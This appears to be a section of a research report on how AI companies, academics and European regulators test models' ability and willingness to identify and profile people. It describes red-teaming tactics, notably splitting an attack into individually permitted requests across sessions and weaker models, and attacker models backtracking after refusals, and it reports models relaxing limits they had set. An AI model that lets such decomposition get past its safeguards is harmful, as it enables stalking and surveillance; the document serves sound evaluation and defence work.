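
### Anthropic's surveillance conversations

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the new model's abilities and safety, describes a revised set of tests on tracking and surveillance. Policy experts write a specification for each test, with a user's persona, aims and tactics. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays that user and tries to steer a long conversation towards harm. Anthropic grades each conversation against a rubric for surveillance and reports the share in which the model behaved appropriately throughout.

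This score measures a model's willingness to identify people. A model gets credit for declining whether or not it could have found the person, and loses credit for complying even if it names somebody at random. The score could therefore fall without any change in capability, or stay the same while the model gets much better at identifying people.

Anthropic doesn't list the scenarios, but it gives one example in which Sonnet 5 built a taxonomy for profiling people at a user's request, then declined to apply it to social media posts. The company's reviewers counted this as an improvement because the model had distinguished a conceptual framework from its use on real people. That is a reasonable place to draw the line if the conversation ends there, but a user could take the taxonomy to another model, and sorting posts into categories is easy.

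Outside testers found the same weakness in a different field. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that the firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to help attack software. In ten sessions, the testers split an attack into requests that Anthropic's policy allows and never showed the model the overall aim. Four of those sessions produced a working attack, each with help from a less capable model. Wen and Li got many of their interview matches by splitting the task in a similar way, so a surveillance test that follows one conversation with one model will probably miss some of the most practical attacks.

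The same card introduces tests on influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. The harms they cover include profiling dissidents and activists. Some of the requests look like ordinary office work, such as classifying posts or structuring data, and the simulated user gradually reveals their purpose. In these tests, partial help counts as harmful even if the model stops before the end. Under that rule, building the taxonomy might have counted against Sonnet 5.

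The new set has sixteen scenarios with ten conversations each. If only one scenario involves profiling dissidents, a model could fail all ten of those conversations and lose about six percentage points overall. Conversations from the same scenario also tend to have similar results. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the 160 conversations provide about as much information as 57 independent ones, and a score of 90% has a margin of error of about eight points instead of five.

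Anthropic's September releases did worse on surveillance than the models before them. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model), Mythos 5.1 behaved appropriately less often than Mythos 5. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported another decline in the surveillance conversations. Across several kinds of harm, reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 transcripts noticed that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted or relaxed a limit it had already set. Both habits could help someone who assembles a profile one harmless question at a time.

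The instructions in Anthropic's chat product narrowed the gaps for Mythos 5.1, and the company says its production safeguards, which these tests leave out, also narrow them. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) described Fable's strong safeguards against misuse as covering cybersecurity and biology, neither of which someone needs in order to find a person.

### How the same company tests hacking

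Anthropic's cyber tests show what a fuller evaluation of identification could look like. With safeguards off, Anthropic asked Sonnet 5 to reproduce known software flaws, and the model succeeded on 52.7% of 1,507 tasks. With the default safeguards on, it scored zero. Together, the two figures show what the model can do and what an ordinary user can get from it. For biology, the company also tests a "helpful-only" version of each model, with the safeguards against harmful answers removed, and reports the highest score any version achieved.

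A developer could run synthetic interviews like Wen and Li's on a helpful-only model and then on the public product. The first run would measure capability without the refusals that distort the results of many of the published experiments, and the second would measure what the safeguards prevent.

The attacker in the cyber tests is also more persistent. To test Fable 5.1's safeguards, Anthropic gave an attacking model up to 400 calls and let it return to an earlier point in the conversation whenever the safeguards blocked it. The same setup would suit a surveillance test, since a stalker who is refused can open a new chat.

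Companies also have evidence from records of how people use their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists surveillance among seven kinds of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new and says they aren't typical. The cases show that people try to use its models for surveillance, which few other sources can show, but they don't show how often. Monitoring also can't detect identifications that people carry out with open-weight models on their own computers.

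### OpenAI's tests of faces and voices

In its 2023 system card for GPT-4, OpenAI reported that the model could connect someone's Rutgers email account with a New Jersey phone number and explain that the university's location linked the two. The company warned that someone could combine such abilities with outside data to try to identify people, and said it had trained the model to refuse these requests. The example links data through quasi-identifiers, although a shared state alone would match millions of people.

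OpenAI's later published tests dealt with more direct identification. *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reported that a version of GPT-4 that accepts images refused more than 98% of requests to identify people in photographs. *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that further training of GPT-4o, which accepts speech, had raised the share of correct refusals to identify a speaker by voice from 83% to 98%. The model also became better at complying when it should, for example when asked who had spoken a famous quotation. OpenAI separately tested whether the model declined to guess traits such as intelligence or religion from a speaker's voice.

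It is good practice to test both requests a model should refuse and requests it should answer, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first kind alone. But faces and voices are close to direct identifiers. A refusal to name the woman in a photograph is almost no evidence of whether the model will work out who wrote 300 forum posts, a task in which no single request has to mention a face, a voice or a name.

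### Frameworks for severe risks

Companies run their most expensive tests on capabilities they think could cause a catastrophe, and the results affect how they handle a model. When OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra met its framework's Critical threshold for cyber capability, it isolated the model more strictly, encrypted the model's saved versions and required an alignment evaluation before its own staff could use the model.

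The leading companies' published lists include no comparable threshold for re-identification. The Sonnet 5 card assesses the model against four threats from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research in key domains, help with known chemical or biological weapons, and help with new ones. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement capabilities. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, and misalignment.

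These documents don't discuss whether to track re-identification, but OpenAI's general criteria suggest why it wouldn't qualify. A tracked risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Re-identification arguably meets all of these except severity. Researchers have demonstrated and measured it, OpenAI counts a risk as new if AI makes something possible at a much lower cost, and the harm can't be undone once a stalker has learned an address.

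The obstacle is severity, which OpenAI defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If each correct identification did $10,000 of damage on average, an invented figure, it would take 20 million identifications to do $200 billion of damage. Lermen and colleagues' agent cost $1.50 to $6 per correct name, so 20 million would cost $30 million to $120 million. A government could afford that, but it would need 20 million people as easy to find as Hacker News users who had linked their own profiles, and a way of using the names that did $10,000 of damage per person.

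A stronger argument for a threshold is that a state able to identify every anonymous critic might do more damage by silencing people than the sum of individual losses would capture. A stronger argument against one is that severe-risk frameworks work by delaying a release or restricting access until safeguards are ready, and models that can identify people who post a lot on forums are already on sale or free to download. Ordinary usage rules may suit harm of this size better, but a company would still need to measure the capability to know how strict to make them.

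Anthropic has a tiered threshold for harmful manipulation, which is a precedent for covering risks other than weapons and hacking. It tested a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 on planning and running influence campaigns. The score fell in the second tier's range, but Anthropic considered the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and its targets were simulated people. A threshold for re-identification could have both problems, since synthetic authors may be easier to find than real ones.

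The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, may push companies to assess re-identification. It lists four risks that signatories must always assess, including harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code's examples include risks to privacy and personal data. A company could therefore add re-identification to its assessments without new legislation.

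A threshold would not guarantee a clear verdict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic's biology assessment of Mythos 5.2 doesn't make clear what score would have crossed the next threshold. Graders estimated that the biology reports teams wrote with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days in the same exercise for Claude Opus 5.5. This is a useful measure of uplift, and far more than developers publish about identification. But judging whether 15 days is dangerous or acceptable requires a cutoff chosen beforehand.

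### Tests of what a model has memorised

Academic researchers have studied privacy in machine learning for much longer than they have studied the profiling of people from scattered data, and many of their tests measure what a model retains from its training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-2 generate 600,000 pieces of text and used several statistical signs of memorisation to choose 1,800 of them. They confirmed that 604 of the chosen texts came from the training data. Of those 604, 46 contained people's names outside news stories and 32 contained contact details, some of them for businesses.

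The test measures a real leak, because a model that has memorised a page can reveal somebody's phone number. But the model only has to repeat details that were already together on that page. A model that had memorised nothing would pass the test, and could still identify the chemistry teacher by reading her posts and searching for her choir.

Membership inference is a related test in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This matters if the data are sensitive, such as a clinic's patient records, because being in them reveals that someone was treated there. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several of these attacks on models with between 160 million and 12 billion parameters. Most of the attacks barely beat random guessing. Some earlier attacks had succeeded because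 the texts from outside the training data were more recent, so an attack could do well by picking up on their date.

Neither kind of test yields any of the four outcomes, but both help evaluators interpret a correct name. If a model can complete a person's blog post word for word, an evaluator has good reason to suspect it named the author from memory. Failure to complete the post is weaker evidence that it didn't, because a model can store the facts that someone teaches chemistry and sings in a choir without storing any sentence about them.

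In *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025), Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and concluded that researchers give memorisation far more attention than its share of the danger justifies. They consider other risks more immediate, including the collection of users' conversations, leaks by agents, and inference that is easy enough for ordinary people to use for surveillance.

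A count of papers can show where researchers have spent their time but not which harms are worst, and Mireshghallah and Li's ranking of harms rests on argument and case studies. Researchers have concentrated on memorisation partly for practical reasons. An evaluator can check a memorised sentence against the training data and be certain of the result, whereas checking an inference about an anonymous stranger may require knowledge that only the stranger has. Developers also cause memorisation and can reduce it, for example by removing duplicate pages from the training data. They have no similar fix for inference, because a model works out that a writer lives in Melbourne with the same skill that makes it useful for reading.

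### Disclosure in the wrong setting

Because some assistants read people's email and files, researchers also test whether models pass information to someone who shouldn't have it. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) draws on contextual integrity, the theory that privacy depends on whether information is shared in a way that suits its setting. For example, a doctor may properly share a patient's diagnosis with a specialist but not with the patient's employer.

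PrivacyLens starts from 493 privacy norms, each specifying the kind of information, the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient and the means of transmission. It expands each norm into a short story and then into a record of an assistant at work, which stops just before a final step such as sending a message. The model under test has to take that step. Even when instructed to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in about 39%. The models did much better when asked directly whether sharing the information would be acceptable, so a test that only questions a model about privacy will overestimate how well it protects privacy when it acts.

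*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that use websites, such as a shop or a forum. Each agent receives a task and some private information, only part of which may be relevant, and the benchmark measures whether the agent enters the irrelevant part on the site. This tests data minimisation, the principle of using no more personal data than a task needs.

Both benchmarks test whether an assistant keeps private a sensitive fact it already has. Neither tests attribute inference, but disclosure and inference can each contribute to the other. If an agent posts a user's employer on one site and their home town on another, each disclosure may look minor when tasks are scored separately, but together they supply quasi-identifiers that someone else could use to identify the user.

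### Tests that require a combination

Since 2025, several teams have built benchmarks in which private information leaks only when someone combines separate pieces of information. Qiao and colleagues test this within one assistant that has access to several tools, and Gurung and colleagues test it across an assistant's web searches. Patil and colleagues distribute individually harmless pieces among several agents and let an attacker question the agents in turn.

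Patil and colleagues also compared defences. Asking each agent to reason step by step about privacy before answering blocked only about 39% of the sensitive sequences of questions. A second defence, in which each agent considered what the questioner might already know and be trying to find out, blocked up to 97% but also stopped some legitimate work. In a third, the agents shared what they knew about the conversation and voted on whether to answer. This best balanced blocking sensitive sequences with allowing legitimate work. The comparison supports the old argument for judging steps together, because an agent that considers only its own reply doesn't know which pieces the attacker holds and so can't recognise the last missing one.

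The score does not measure how sharing that knowledge reduces the user's privacy. Agents that pool their records of a user's questions create a fuller file on that user than any one of them had before.

These benchmarks come closest to measuring combination gain, but they cover the outcomes unevenly. The ones about tools, searches and groups of agents concern facts about a user or a company. InferLink tests linkage and requires the model to combine information. AgentDoxx tests naming people on the open web, but it gives the model a whole interview, so its score doesn't show whether one of the eight answers would have been enough. An evaluator could check this with fairly little work by taking the interviews a model had solved and giving it each answer separately.

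The clues in the designed cases were also written to fit together. Real histories contain contradictions, jokes and much irrelevant material, and an attacker doesn't know in advance that a solution exists. High leakage on such a benchmark shows that a model can complete a short chain of reasoning, but the rate on messier data could be much lower.

### European and British tests of anonymity

The law had to define identification long before language models made it cheap, because data protection rules apply to personal data and stop applying once data are anonymous. In *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014), the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's group of national data protection authorities, set out three risks to check:

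- Singling out is isolating the records that belong to one person.
- Linkability is connecting two or more records about the same person or the same group of people.
- Inference is deducing the value of an attribute, with significant probability, from other attributes.

Two of these, linkage and attribute inference, correspond to outcomes that evaluators measure. Singling out doesn't require naming the person, so a pseudonymous account fails that check from the start because the site keeps one person's posts on one page. The chemistry teacher's account and an account whose owner has never revealed a personal fact would both fail, although an agent might name the teacher for two dollars and never name the other person.

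The checks also expose weaknesses that a test of whether people can be named would miss. For example, a hospital might release data that satisfy k-anonymity with groups of five, so nobody can tell which record in a group belongs to which patient. But if all five patients in a group have diabetes, anyone who knows that a neighbour is in that group learns that the neighbour has diabetes.

The Working Party's definition of inference was open to the imputation objection because it set no threshold or baseline for "significant probability". A guess that a retired man in a particular town owns his home may be right nine times in ten without using his data. The European Data Protection Board, which succeeded the Working Party, partly addresses this problem in the draft guidelines that Brännvall and colleagues describe. Under those guidelines, a guess that works equally well with and without a person's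 records would not count against the data.

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) recommends the motivated intruder test, in which an organisation imagines or hires someone who wants to identify a person in the data. This intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public records, and may ask people who know something. The ICO does not assume that the intruder has specialist skills such as hacking, or will commit a crime to get information. In the basic version, the intruder has no prior knowledge of the person, though the ICO also advises organisations to consider what friends, relatives or colleagues might recognise.

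This is essentially an open-web test with a human attacker, and d'Entremont and colleagues ran a version of it on Google's search data. It measures naming well because it requires someone to try to name people. Its weakness is that what a "reasonably competent" intruder can do changes as tools improve. Searching a thousand articles for a half-remembered court case used to require a specialist or a patient amateur, but now requires only a subscription to an AI tool. If an organisation passed the test in 2022 and kept its data online, its result no longer reflects what an intruder can do. It should repeat the trial with a current agent and record which model the intruder used.

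### *EDPS v SRB* and the question of whose means count

Lawyers also disagree about whose ability to identify people matters. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered a dispute over 1,104 comments from people affected by the failure of a Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that handled the failure, had collected the comments and sent them to the consultancy Deloitte, replacing each name with a code that only the Board could match to a person. Some commenters complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, found that the Board had broken the rules. A lower court annulled that decision.

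On 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back. It held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it. It also held that coded data may be personal for the Board, which has the key, but not for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying who wrote the comments. But the Board's duty to inform people depended on its own position when it collected the comments, so Deloitte's inability to identify the writers did not remove that duty.

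Under the judgment, whether a text is legally personal data for a recipient depends on that recipient's auxiliary data and tools, so a test has to simulate them. An organisation that shares interviews with a single contractor might test an agent with only the files and services available to that contractor. One that publishes interviews has to assume that some recipients will have the best agent on the market.

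It also makes free text harder to classify. Replacing names with codes protects authors only from readers who need the key to identify them, and the comments themselves may contain an author's shareholding, profession or grievance against the bank. If a language model can identify a tenth of the authors from their comments, the missing key protects only the rest, and nobody knows which authors can be identified until somebody tries. Existing law has no agreed identification rate at which the whole dataset would become personal data.

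In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a version of the relative approach to the General Data Protection Regulation. Under the proposal, information would not be personal for an organisation that can't identify the person with means it is reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could. The Commission presented this as a clarification that would spare organisations unnecessary duties. In February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities objected that the proposal went beyond the court's case law and would narrow people's protection.

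The clause about later recipients matters most for reconstruction. Practical obscurity fails when data reach someone with better tools, and an organisation with poor tools would have less reason to find out what better tools can do. The organisation could also get a favourable result more easily by testing with a weak model.

### Evaluations against the four outcomes

The table compares these evaluations with the main experiments on reconstruction. "Ability" means the test measures whether the model or intruder succeeds, and "willingness" means it measures whether the model agrees to try.

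| Evaluation | Attribute inference | Linkage | Naming a person | Compiling a profile | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance conversations (Anthropic) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Willingness | What the model could do if it agreed |
| Face and voice tests (OpenAI) | Willingness | No | Willingness | No | Identification from what people write |
| Training-data extraction and membership inference | No | No | No | No | Anything the model works out |
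| PrivacyLens and AgentDAM | No | No | No | No | Facts that the assistant was never given |
| Reddit guessing test (Staab and colleagues) | Ability | No | No | In part | Facts that human readers missed |
| Combination tests (Qiao and colleagues; Patil and colleagues) | Ability | No | No | No | Clues that nobody planted |
| InferLink (Ko and colleagues) | No | Ability, asked and unasked | From a list of ten | No | Large tables and people with no match |
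| Account matching and web search (Lermen and colleagues) | No | Ability | Ability | No | People who hide carefully |
| AgentDoxx (Wen and Li) | No | No | Ability | In part | People with little public trace |
| Volunteers' dossiers (Paleka and colleagues) | Ability | No | No, the agent starts with the name | Ability | People who would not volunteer |
| European anonymity criteria | Ability | Ability | No | No | A rate that counts as failure |
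| Motivated intruder test | No | No | Ability | No | Intruders with specialist skills |
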